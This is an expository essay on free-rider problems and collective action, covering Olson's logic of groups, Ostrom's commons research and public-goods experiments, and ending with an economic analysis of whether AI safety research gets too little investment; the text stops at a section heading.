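# The free-rider problem and collective action, with application to AI safety

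## Olson's argument: why groups fail to act on their common interests

The free-rider problem arises when people can enjoy a good whether or not they help provide it. If enough people free ride, taking the benefit and leaving others to contribute, too little of the good is provided, or none, even though all of them would have been better off contributing a share and having it. Economists and political scientists treat this as the main example of a collective action problem, in which people each make a sensible choice for themselves but end up with a result they all like less than another they could have reached. Union dues, national defense and overfished waters are standard cases. Two questions about artificial intelligence are similar: whether research on making AI systems safe gets too little investment, and whether companies and states can agree to restrain AI development when each would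 rather leave the restraint to others.

The philosopher David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. He thought a thousand people could hardly manage it, because each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson (1965) built a general theory of groups on this difference in *The Logic of Collective Action*.

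Olson argued that a large group of rational people will do nothing to achieve a common goal unless they have some other reason to act, even if they agree perfectly about what they want and how to get it. This contradicted a belief then common across the social sciences, that people with a common interest will act on it. On that view, workers who would gain from a union would form one, and firms in an industry that would gain from a tariff would lobby for it. The belief seemed to follow from ordinary self-interest, but Olson denied that groups must pursue their interests just because individuals do.

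### Collective goods

A collective good (or public good) is a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from the other members of a group once one member has it. Whether a good is collective depends on the group. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route and a private good for people who must buy a seat in the stands. A collective good for one group can harm people outside the group, as a tariff does when it raises prices for customers, so a group's failure to act is not always a loss to the world.

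Many economists also require a public good to have jointness of supply, meaning that one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else. Olson left this property out of his definition, though he thought most of the goods he studied had it to a large degree.

Olson's plainest example is taxes. Defense, police and courts protect everyone in a country, including people who would not have paid for them. States can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a shared culture, yet he observed that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions. Union dues raise the same problem, because the higher wage a union wins goes to every worker in the plant, and one worker's dues hardly affect whether the union wins it.

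All the firms in a competitive industry want a higher price, but the price rises only if total output falls, so each firm wants the others to cut back. If production costs are set aside, a firm with a quarter of the market gains from cutting its own output only when a 1 percent fall in the industry's output raises the price by at least 4 percent. A firm with a thousandth of the market would need a rise of 1,000 percent. Small firms therefore keep expanding, the price drops, and they all lose. The same problem arises if the firms want to lobby the government to prop up the price, because each firm would benefit from the price support whether or not it helped pay for the lobby.

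When a group has thousands of contributors, nobody notices that one has left, so nobody follows. A sensible firm therefore won't pay just because it fears that others will stop if it does. Olson argued that if this fear did make firms pay, it would also keep prices at the monopoly level in every competitive market, which it does not.

### How much will one member buy?

Suppose a group can obtain a good in larger or smaller amounts, T. The group's total gain is V_g, the total cost is C, and member i receives a fraction F_i of the gain. A member who acts alone pays the whole cost and keeps only her own fraction, so she comes out ahead by F_i × V_g − C. She goes on buying until one more unit would cost her as much as it brings her:

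F_i × dV_g/dT = dC/dT

The left side is her share of the group's marginal gain, which is the extra gain from slightly more of the good, and the right side is the marginal cost. The group as a whole does best when the full marginal gain equals the marginal cost. Because she receives only a fraction of that gain, she stops providing the good before the group reaches that point.

She may still buy nothing. The first unit of a collective good tends to be expensive, because someone has to set up an organization or the good comes only in large lumps. She will pay only if her own gain at her stopping point exceeds the total cost, that is, if F_i > C/V_g.

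Suppose T units bring the group a gain of 60T and cost 10 + 5T², where the 10 is the cost of getting started. The marginal gain is 60 and the marginal cost is 10T, so the group's best level is 6 units, which bring 360 and cost 190. The table divides the same total gain equally among different numbers of members and shows what one member would do alone.

| Equal members | Units one member would want | Her own gain | Total cost | Result |
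|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 30 | She buys 2 units |
| 4 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 21.25 | She buys 1.5 units |
| 5 | 1.2 | 14.4 | 17.2 | Nobody buys |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 11.8 | Nobody buys |

In the group of three, the buyer keeps a surplus of 10, and the other two each receive a benefit of 40 without paying. Neither of them will buy a third unit, because it would cost more than the 20 it is worth to each of them. The group ends up with a third of its optimal amount. In the group of ten, a member's share is 0.1 and C/V_g is about 0.33, so the condition fails by a wide margin. Yet if all ten split the cost of 6 units, each would pay 19 and receive a benefit of 36.

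Members will all want the level that is best for the group only if they share marginal costs in the same proportion as marginal gains. Three members who each pay a third of the cost of every unit all want 6 units. Under any other division, someone's share of the marginal cost exceeds her share of the marginal gain, and in a voluntary group she stops paying before the group reaches its best level.

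### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson classified groups by their members' incentives. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone, as in the groups of three and four above. Olson argued that such a group will presumably get the good, but that this is not certain, because each member may hold back in the hope that someone else will provide it.

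An intermediate group has no such member, but each member's contribution is noticed by others. Suppose everyone in the group of ten has agreed to pay 19, and one member quits. If the other nine keep paying, the supply falls from 6 units to about 5.7, and the quitter saves 19 while losing about 2. But the others also lose about 2 each and can see why. If they stop paying in response, she loses the whole arrangement, which was worth 17 to her. That risk may or may not persuade her to keep paying. Olson thought the outcome indeterminate, as in an industry with a handful of large firms, and held that such a group gets none of the good without at least tacit coordination.

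In a latent group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone. If the same gains and costs are divided among 10,000 people, each of the others loses only about two millionths of a unit of value when one person refuses to pay. The others have no reason to respond to a refusal, so no member has a reason to pay. Whether a refusal is noticeable depends on what members know about one another. A group can make refusals visible by publishing who has paid, although Olson doubted that groups could do much beyond improving information.

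Olson gives three reasons why larger groups do worse, and their effects add up. First, each member gets a smaller share of the gain, so anyone who does act stops further short of the amount that would be best for the group. Second, it is less likely that one member, or a small subset, gains enough to carry the whole cost. Third, organizing costs more because there are more people to find, bargain with and hold to an agreement. Olson granted that a large group could still get a little of a very cheap good. He wrote that it was an empirical hypothesis that the goods large groups want are too expensive for this. Critics have since disputed how much size itself explains.

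Olson also thought his argument about latent groups would hold for unselfish people. A farmer who put other farmers' interests above his own would still not cut his output, because the cut would not noticeably help anyone. It would be like fighting a flood with a pail. This seems to me the weakest step in Olson's argument.

A benefit too small for any one person to notice can still be large when summed over thousands of people, and an altruist would count the total. In the worked example, a member who valued everyone's gain as her own would compare 360 with 190 and buy all 6 units if she could afford them. Olson's argument is much stronger for people who count mainly their own gains.

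### The "exploitation" of the great by the small

Unequal groups have a better chance of getting their collective good, but their members don't share the cost in proportion to their gains. Suppose one of the ten members receives half of the total gain. She will buy 3 units alone, gaining 90 at a cost of 55, and the other nine will share another 90 and pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, but said he intended no moral judgment. Bargaining does little to correct it. The large member can threaten to buy less, but the threat is hard to believe because she would lose more than any small member.

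Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) applied the idea to NATO. If an alliance deters attacks on any member, deterrence is a collective good for all of them. A country whose allies arm gets some defense free, which works like a rise in income, and it will normally spend part of that rise on other things. A small country gets the most free defense relative to what it would have bought alone, so it cuts back the most. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore predicted that larger members would spend a larger percentage of their incomes on defense.

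Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on 14 NATO members, using figures for 1964. The United States, with a gross national product (GNP) of $569 billion, spent 9.0 percent of it on defense, while Luxembourg, with a GNP of about $0.5 billion, spent 1.7 percent. Across all 14, the rank correlation between GNP and the percentage spent on defense was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation was significant at the 5 percent level on a one-tailed test, which looks only for a positive link, and they reported that the result held when they controlled for income per person.

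The evidence is suggestive but thin. It covers one year and 14 countries, and the result depends heavily on the largest, the United States. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.36 and is no longer significant. Excluding Portugal, which ranked thirteenth in GNP but second in the share spent on defense, raises the correlation to about 0.73. Olson and Zeckhauser had a reason to expect such cases, because Portugal was using troops against the independence movement in Angola for its own purposes, and the alliance benefited only incidentally. Such private benefits give a country an incentive to contribute more, so Olson and Zeckhauser reached the odd conclusion that an alliance whose members distrust one another may end up with larger forces.

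They also allowed an exception. In times of extreme danger, a country may put everything it gains from its allies' efforts back into defense. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew.

### Coercion and selective incentives

Olson argued that large unions and lobbies still exist because they rely on selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Coercion works through penalties, and taxation is its most familiar form.

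Unions relied mainly on the closed shop, under which an employer hires only union members. By Olson's figures, roughly 95 percent of unionized American workers were covered by rules that made membership compulsory or very hard to avoid. Workers' own behavior fits the theory well. When Congress required secret ballots on compulsory membership, unions won 97 percent of them over four years, which suggests that workers wanted unions. Yet in the locals that two researchers studied, often fewer than 5 percent of members came to meetings. Workers who skip meetings but vote to make everyone join, themselves included, are behaving like citizens who vote for a tax and then pay as little of it as the law allows.

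The historical evidence is less decisive. American union membership rose from 447,000 to 2,072,000 between 1897 and 1904, as strikes for union recognition multiplied. Olson took this as a sign that compulsion built the unions, but he warned that the strike figures might be unreliable. He also acknowledged that during a later wave of growth, rising membership might have caused the strikes.

A lobby cannot usually compel anyone to join. According to Olson's by-product theory, the lobbies of large groups depend on organizations that attract or compel members for some other reason. The American Medical Association offered doctors help against malpractice suits and a journal they wanted to read. The Farm Bureau, a national farmers' organization, ran insurance companies and cooperatives that generally kept their benefits for members. Its membership grew from 163,000 in 1933 to 1,275,000 in 1947,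 and it seems to have grown fast when polls and elections showed its policies to be least popular, so its lobbying is unlikely to explain the growth. Industries with few firms rely less on such separate benefits. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers and taxpayers, who number in the millions, had no comparable organization.

Social pressure is also a selective incentive, since friends can shun a person who does not contribute. It works mainly where members know one another, so a large group can use it only if it is organized as a federation of small groups. Not every group has rewards and penalties it can use. Olson pointed out in *collective action* (2008), an entry for a dictionary of economics, that the unemployed cannot make membership a condition of employment and have no workplace to picket.

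The National Farmers Organization, a small group, had tried and failed to raise prices by holding crops off the market. Olson said it would count against his theory if the group ever succeeded without violence or other selective incentives. He also acknowledged that the theory offers little insight into charities, religious groups and people who work for lost causes. If we say that donors give in return for a private feeling of moral worth, then every action fits the theory and no evidence could refute it.

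### Inclusive and exclusive goods

Lobbies welcome new members, while firms in a market would like their rivals to disappear. Olson attributed the difference to the kind of good each group seeks. Inclusive collective goods are not used up when more people share them. A tax cut for an industry, for example, is worth as much to each firm if another firm joins the campaign. Exclusive collective goods are fixed in amount, so members lose whatever an outsider gains. Olson's main example is a price above the competitive level, because buyers will take only a limited amount at that price and each firm's sales leave less for the others. The same firms can form an inclusive group when they lobby for a tariff and an exclusive one when they try to restrict output.

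Free riding does more damage to an agreement to restrict output than to a tariff campaign. If one firm gives nothing to the campaign, the others can still go ahead and benefit from the tariff. But a firm that stays out of an output agreement can expand while the others cut back, taking the sales they give up. If the others keep cutting output to defend the price, that firm can in principle take all their sales. An exclusive good therefore usually needs the participation of every member who remains in the group.

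That requirement gives each member unusual bargaining power. Because everyone's consent is needed, any member can hold out for most of the gain, and if they all do so, they may never reach an agreement. How much harm one holdout does depends on how fast it can grow. If its costs rise steeply as it expands, it captures only part of what the others give up, and the agreement may survive with some loss to them.

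## Ostrom and other critics: when groups cooperate anyway

Many of Olson's critics accepted that people weigh their own costs and gains, but denied that this leads to his conclusion about large groups. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), argued that the effect of size depends on jointness of supply, which is whether a good costs the same however many people share it. Larger groups do worse when the cost rises with the number of people sharing, but when it stays the same, an extra member doesn't make anyone less willing to contribute.

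### Does size prevent cooperation?

The earlier worked example held the group's total gain at 60 per unit, so each member of a larger group gained less. Suppose instead that each member gains 20 per unit however many others share the good, and that T units still cost 10 + 5T². A member acting alone then buys 2 units, gaining 40 at a cost of 30, whether the group has three members or ten.

| Equal members | Units one member buys | Best level for the group | Group's net gain from 2 units | Group's net gain at the best level |
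|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 90 | 170 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 370 | 1,990 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 3,970 | 199,990 |

Larger groups still provide some of the good here, because the group's total gain rises as fast as each member's share of it shrinks. But they fall further short of the best amount for the group. The group of three gets a third of its best amount, and the group of ten gets a tenth.

Olson discussed this case in a footnote. He imagined a small group with a good so cheap that any one member would buy it, then supposed that millions of people joined while the cost stayed the same. Each newcomer would raise the amount that would be best for the group but give the buyer no reason to buy more. He called the case "surely empirically trivial".

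Olson was right that groups provide too little of a shared good, but he had less reason to call joint goods, which cost the same however many people share them, a trivial case, since he saw jointness in most of the goods he studied. Oliver and Marwell pointed out that lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. They agreed that large groups often go without a good, but blamed its high cost, not the number of people sharing it. Someone who would gain $20 from a bridge won't build it alone, whether a thousand other people would use it or a million.

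The political scientist Russell Hardin offered a better measure than group size in *Collective Action* (1982). His measure, k, is the smallest number of members who would come out ahead by providing the good themselves while everyone else contributed nothing. In the changed example, k is 1 for a group of any size. In the original example, where members divide a fixed total, k is 3 in a group of ten and 2,358 in a group of 10,000. Three people might well reach an agreement, but among 2,358, each could drop out almost unnoticed, which is the problem Olson described.

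A larger group can even be more likely to succeed, because it is more likely to include someone unusually rich or keen. Oliver and Marwell imagined a computer center that will join an international network only if one user pays the whole fee, which one user in a hundred would do. A center with 10 users has about a 10 percent chance of joining. With 100 users the chance is about 63 percent, and with 1,000 it is close to certain. A larger group may also need fewer contributors. In another of their examples, users who would give $5 each on average must raise $125 for shared software. That takes 25 people if everyone would give exactly $5. If a few would give much more, the 15 most generous can cover it in a group of 100, and the 7 most generous in a group of 10,000. The contributors still have to find one another, which is easier for rich donors who already move in the same circles than for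 people scattered across a city.

Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001) examines the case that seems to favor Olson most, in which groups compete for a prize and the winners divide it. Each group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Doubling a group halves what each member stands to win, so each tries less hard. But if the marginal cost of effort rises as a person gives more, as it does with time, members may cut back by much less than half. If it rises with the square of effort, for instance, each member cuts back by about 29 percent, and the doubled group puts in about 41 percent more in total before its rivals respond. Esteban and Ray proved that larger groups are more likely to win whenever marginal cost rises more than in proportion to effort, even if the prize is entirely private. Each member of the larger group is still left with less.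 The result counts against Olson's view that small groups are more effective, but not against his view that free riding leaves every group short of its best level.

### Experiments on group size

In laboratory studies, each participant usually gets some money or tokens to keep or contribute to a group account. Each contribution pays every member, including the contributor, the same small amount. That amount is less than the contribution, so a self-interested player gives nothing, even though the group earns more if everyone gives.

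Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 such experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each student had 50 tokens in each round, usually for ten rounds, and most earned extra course credit instead of cash. When each token given returned 0.30 of a token to every member, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. When the return was 0.75, group size made no clear difference. In the groups of 100, 37 to 39 percent of members gave nothing in the last round, but some of them hadn't logged in, and the software recorded a missing decision as a zero.

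This shows that adding people does not by itself reduce giving. But it does not closely test Olson's latent group, because the return to each member stayed fixed as the group grew. With a return of 0.30, full cooperation was worth an extra 10 cents per person per round in a group of 4 and $14.50 in a group of 100. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, the gain was again 10 cents, and contributions declined as they had in small groups. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) had likewise found that larger groups did worse when each member's return fell as the group grew. *Cooperation in small groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) found that groups of eight gave more than groups of four when the return was low, but less when it was high.

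A closer test of Olson needs large groups and tiny returns. In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues linked four German laboratories so that groups of 60 or 100 people could play for cash. Each euro given returned 2 or 4 cents to every member, so the contributor lost at least 96 cents. These groups still gave between 11 and 23 percent of their money over ten rounds, compared with 27 percent in groups of eight whose members got back 25 cents per euro. Weimann and colleagues concluded that the results contradict Olson. The results do contradict the prediction that a large group will give nothing, but pure self-interest predicts that groups of eight will give nothing too. Giving in the large groups also fell to only 3 to 8 percent by the last round.

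Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that the social benefits of contributing, which Olson linked mainly to small groups, can increase with group size. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia on the mainland. Contributors elsewhere could still edit, but they had lost many of their readers and fellow editors. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that these contributors reduced their contributions by 42.8 percent on average, although by Olson's reasoning a smaller group should have given each of them more reason to contribute. Zhang and Zhu argue that people get more social benefit from contributing when the group is larger. The block may also have made the work harder, since editors build on one another's articles.

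### Ostrom's alternative to state control and private ownership

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how groups had dealt with free-rider problems. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) examines common-pool resources, such as fisheries and aquifers. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and each person's use leaves less for others. The biologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders sharing a pasture will ruin it, because each gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. Many writers concluded that such resources must be either controlled by the state or divided among private owners. Ostrom accepted that the danger was real but denied that these were the only two remedies.

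Ostrom objected that state control assumes the government knows who is doing what. She imagined two herders who each earn 10 if both show restraint and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. A government that always catches overgrazers and fines them 2 solves the problem, since overgrazing beside a restrained neighbor now earns 9. But if the government misses 30 percent of overgrazers and fines 30 percent of innocent herders, overgrazing beside a restrained neighbor earns 9.6 on average, while restraint earns 9.4. Both herders then overgraze and pay fines, which leaves them worse off than with no government. The fine works only if the government is right more than 75 percent of the time.

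Private ownership has practical limits too. A moving stock of fish is hard to divide, and where rain is patchy, a herder who owns one plot may have no grass in a year when his neighbor has plenty. Ostrom argued that users can instead write their own rules and pay to enforce them. They often know more than a distant official about the resource and each other.

Her best-known example, which draws on fieldwork by the anthropologist Robert Netting, is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. In 1483 the residents signed articles founding an association to regulate their shared summer pasture, forests and waste land. A rule of 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows up to the pasture than he could feed through the winter. Winter hay came from private land, so a family could not expand its herd just because the summer grass was free. The villagers counted the cows as soon as the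 animals reached the mountain, and also used the count to set each family's share of the cheese. The official who fined offenders could keep half of each fine. Outsiders who bought land in the village gained no right to the commons. The villagers kept the pasture productive for centuries while owning their fields and gardens privately.

Ostrom compared cases like this one with others in which users had failed, and identified eight "design principles" that the lasting arrangements tended to share. The table shows how each principle changes a potential free rider's choice.

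| Design principle | Effect on a possible free rider |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Restraint pays more, because outsiders can't take what members leave |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Complying costs less, and those who pay more get more |
| Users can help change the rules | Someone with a bad rule can try to change it instead of breaking it |
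| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Cheating is riskier, and honest users learn that others are complying |
| Penalties that start small and rise | A first offender learns that people noticed, and a repeat offender loses more |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Cheats can't easily plead confusion, and honest mistakes don't start a collapse |
| Governments accept the users' right to make rules | A cheat can't escape a fine by appealing to outside officials |
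| Layers of organization, where the resource is part of a larger system | One local group can't so easily push its costs onto another |

Penalties in some of the lasting systems were small compared with what a user could gain by cheating, so fear of punishment can't fully explain why users followed the rules. Ostrom thought that many users committed to following the rules as long as most others did. Monitoring reassured them that others were not taking advantage of them, and a small fine was often enough to get an offender to comply again.

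Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. They proposed splitting three of the principles in two, for example by separating the boundary around the resource from the boundary around its users. Most of this evidence comes from comparing communities that already differ in other ways. Neighbors who trust each other may find it easier both to write good rules and to look after a pasture, so the studies can't show how much a distrustful community would gain by adopting the same rules.

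### Talking, matching and punishing

Laboratory experiments can separate some of these influences. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) had groups of eight divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose return per token fell as the group invested more. When players had 25 tokens each and could not talk, they earned 21 percent of the maximum possible from the resource. A single discussion raised this to 55 percent, and repeated discussions raised it to 73 percent. Standard theory predicts that talking would make no difference, because nobody could enforce the players' promises.

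One likely reason it did is conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others do. When Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would give at each possible average contribution by the others, about half gave more as the others gave more, and about 30 percent always gave nothing. For conditional cooperators, this is close to an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the others to do so, and talking can change what they expect. Conditional cooperation also helps explain why giving usually declines when people can't talk, since conditional cooperators give less as free riders pull the average down.

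Small differences at the start can then last. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran a ten-round game with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, playing anonymously in groups of five. Each player had up to 12 lempiras a round to keep or give, in an area where rural incomes are about 50 lempiras a day. Contributions soon split into a high path and a low one, and the two rarely converged. If about 60 percent of players gave more than average in the first few rounds, cooperation was very likely to stay high. They estimated that when the others gave more or less in one round, a player's own giving rose or fell by almost as much in the next. Falls from the high path were more common than recoveries, though people with more friends in their village were less likely to fall. They suggest getting well-connected people to contribute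 early, but they infer this from the pattern in the data, and a direct trial would be better evidence.

Punishment has a more mixed record. In Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's experiment, players who could pay a fee to fine one another but could not talk earned 37 percent of the maximum. Subtracting the fines and fees left them with only 9 percent. Groups that talked once and then chose to adopt a system of fines earned 93 percent, or 90 percent after fines and fees. Only a few groups had this choice, and those that adopted fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

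A much larger experiment supports the same general conclusion. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested 7,100 people under 360 sets of conditions, varying 14 features such as group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. In the first wave, allowing punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent but lowered efficiency, a measure of the group's earnings after the costs of punishment, from 0.71 to 0.63. A second wave found a smaller drop in efficiency, from 0.72 to 0.68, which fell just short of statistical significance. In that wave, punishment cut efficiency by 44 percent under some conditions and raised it by 29 percent under others. The best single predictor of punishment's effect was whether players could communicate.

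Punishing free riders is itself a collective good, because the punisher bears the cost while the whole group benefits if the offender behaves better. Each member would therefore rather leave it to someone else. Carpenter explains in *Punishing free-riders* that standard theory implies the threat of costly punishment isn't credible and won't deter free riding in a group of any size. Yet experiments show that people do punish, even at considerable cost to themselves.

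Lasting institutions don't have to rely on this willingness. Törbel's official had a selective incentive to catch offenders, because he kept half the fine. Where farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next farmer is already waiting at the ditch and can see whether the one before him takes too long. How monitors are chosen can also matter. Papamichalis and colleagues cite research on Ugandan farming cooperatives in which groups that elected monitors with the power to punish contributed more than groups whose monitors were assigned at random.

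### How far the lessons extend

Ostrom concentrated on local resources, each within a single country and supporting between 50 and 15,000 people. The users expected to live alongside each other for a long time, and they could usually see each other's use of the resource, such as a cow on the pasture or an open irrigation gate. *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), which she wrote with four co-authors, describes the difficulties of global problems. There are more people to organize, they have less in common, and conditions change faster. International agreements often need the consent of every country they bind, which lets a reluctant government hold out for special treatment. People could sometimes learn from ruining a local resource and move on to another, but they can't do that with the planet.

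For larger problems, Ostrom proposed polycentric governance, in which many centers of decision overlap and each has some independence. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) she argued against waiting for a single global treaty. Households, cities, states and groups of countries can all cut emissions, and they often benefit directly from doing so, such as through lower fuel bills or cleaner air. Many separate efforts also let people compare policies and show doubters that others are doing their part. *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size* (2016), a laboratory study of climate cooperation in China, suggests that negotiating in smaller groups and imposing economic sanctions on countries that refuse to cooperate might also help.

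Ostrom did not claim that this would remove the free-rider problem. She warned that industries might move their emissions to places with weaker rules, that governments might adopt inconsistent policies, and that some projects would claim credit for cuts they had not made. The shortfall that Olson identified also remains, because a city that cuts emissions for cleaner air and cheaper heating has reason to stop when further cuts would cost more than they are worth to the city, even if their benefit to the world would far exceed their cost.

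## Does AI safety research get too little investment?

If a company keeps only part of the benefit of the AI safety research it pays for, it has reason to stop too soon, as Ostrom's city does with emission cuts. How much it keeps depends on the work. A better method of alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers intend) is a collective good once a company publishes it, because every rival can use it. So is a shared test for dangerous behavior. A safeguard that stops one company's chatbot from inventing refund policies is largely a private good, because it makes that company's product easier to sell. Other safeguards protect people who are neither the company nor its customers, such as those who would have lost money to a fraud that a model might have helped plan. Economists call this protection an external benefit.

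The same work can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may please customers and also make a disaster less likely. A company can also keep a new method secret, so that its rivals must rediscover it or do without it.

### The case for underinvestment

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private investors put too little into invention, because others can copy an idea. *Position* (2025), a paper proposing that leading AI companies release small versions of their models for outside research, applies his argument to AI safety. The company doing the research bears the whole cost. Gan (2026) explains in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety research takes computing power, or compute, that could otherwise serve customers or help develop stronger models. Rivals who copy the results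 can keep their own compute for those uses.

Companies also have less incentive to invest in safety when the harm falls on outsiders. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer does not. Courts could make developers pay for such harm, but it is unclear how well existing liability law suits AI, because the developer, the firm that builds a product on the model and the user may all share responsibility. This problem differs from free riding among companies, since even a company without rivals would have too little reason to protect outsiders.

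The people who would benefit from safer AI could pay for it themselves, but there are billions of them, so they form a latent group, in which nobody would notice a single donation. Future people would also benefit, but they can't contribute.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) formalizes the argument as it applies to benchmarks, the sets of test questions researchers use to compare AI models. A question helps tell the best models apart only if it is near the limit of what they can do. Easy questions stop being useful as models improve, and questions that leak into training data lose their value sooner. Models outscored people on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within eighteen months of its release. Writing harder questions requires scarce, expensive experts.

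Suppose a benchmark of quality B is worth V(B) to society, an investment of I costs C(I), and the producer captures a fraction α of the value. The producer stops investing when

α × V′(B) × dB/dI = C′(I)

This is Olson's condition for a member who acts alone, with α in place of F_i. In the first worked example, a producer who captured a third of the gain would provide 2 units instead of 6, but one who captured 95 percent would provide 5.7. Esposito and Zhang prove that the producer invests too little whenever α is below 1, but they don't estimate α, so the shortfall could be large or trivial.

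*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) extends the argument to preparing for AI failures. Shared emergency plans would help many organizations, but only a few would have to slow their work or keep staff and equipment in reserve. Companies can also free ride by waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. This delay may reduce the industry's profits, but it isn't obviously bad for safety.

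### Why companies may invest anyway

Customers pay for some safety directly, because few businesses want a model that leaks their data or ignores instructions. There are also only a few frontier developers, and one of them might gain enough from shared research to pay for it alone, which would make the developers a privileged group. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that an AI accident comparable to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer with a large share of the market would bear much of that loss.

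Suppose a research program costs $100 million and prevents expected losses of $10 billion, of which one developer would bear 2 percent. The developer avoids $200 million in losses, so it will pay for the whole program itself. Spending another $100 million would prevent a further $3 billion of losses, 30 times the cost. But the developer's share of that would be only $60 million, so it won't fund the extra work, which could then go undone.

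The number of developers may also matter because firms race to be first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed. This result favors small groups, as Olson did, but the race could occur even if no firm could copy another's safety research.

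A reputation for safety can work as a selective incentive, because it rewards only the company that earns it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, describes this effect in hiring. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and expects rivals to adopt published safety methods as well.

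The mechanism is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But Amodei has an interest in the conclusion because it supports his decision to build a leading AI company. His account of recruiting also includes no named rival or practice that a reader could check. A rival that becomes interested in a practice may not adopt it. The incentive should work best for practices that recruits can see and judge, and a practice attracts fewer recruits once every company has it. Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He adds that his strategy works best for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

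### Tsoy's model of who pays

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much safety the market will supply when one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies that use the model to run a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider's does not. The model has four steps:

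1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the model, n.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much further safety training to do for its own product, k.
4. The firms choose how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only itself. Each unit a firm sells costs it

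c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how much poor training adds to it, and β sets how quickly more training reduces the added cost. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's training data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data does.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The firm counts the whole gain when it decides how much safety training to do, but sales that move from one firm to another are not a gain for the industry. Competing firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. With five firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that the firms aim for a level of safety training about 53 percent above the most profitable level for the industry. This is still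 about 3 percent below the best level once consumers' gains from the products count too.

The provider has a weaker incentive. More training lets it charge higher fees, but bargaining leaves part of the gain with the firms. The provider does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry when it has half the bargaining power, the firms pay by subscription, ρ is 0.5, and the firms also do some training of their own. The firms would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but they don't do so when each bargains over its fee separately.

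In that case the products are no less safe, because each firm makes up the difference, but five firms each pay for training that the provider could have done once. If the provider does all the training, any shortfall makes the products less safe.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the measure of consumers' gains does not subtract the harm they suffer in accidents. The model supports the view that competition can make products more reliable, but it gives no reason to expect companies to do enough for outsiders.

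### What companies spend, and what would be worth spending

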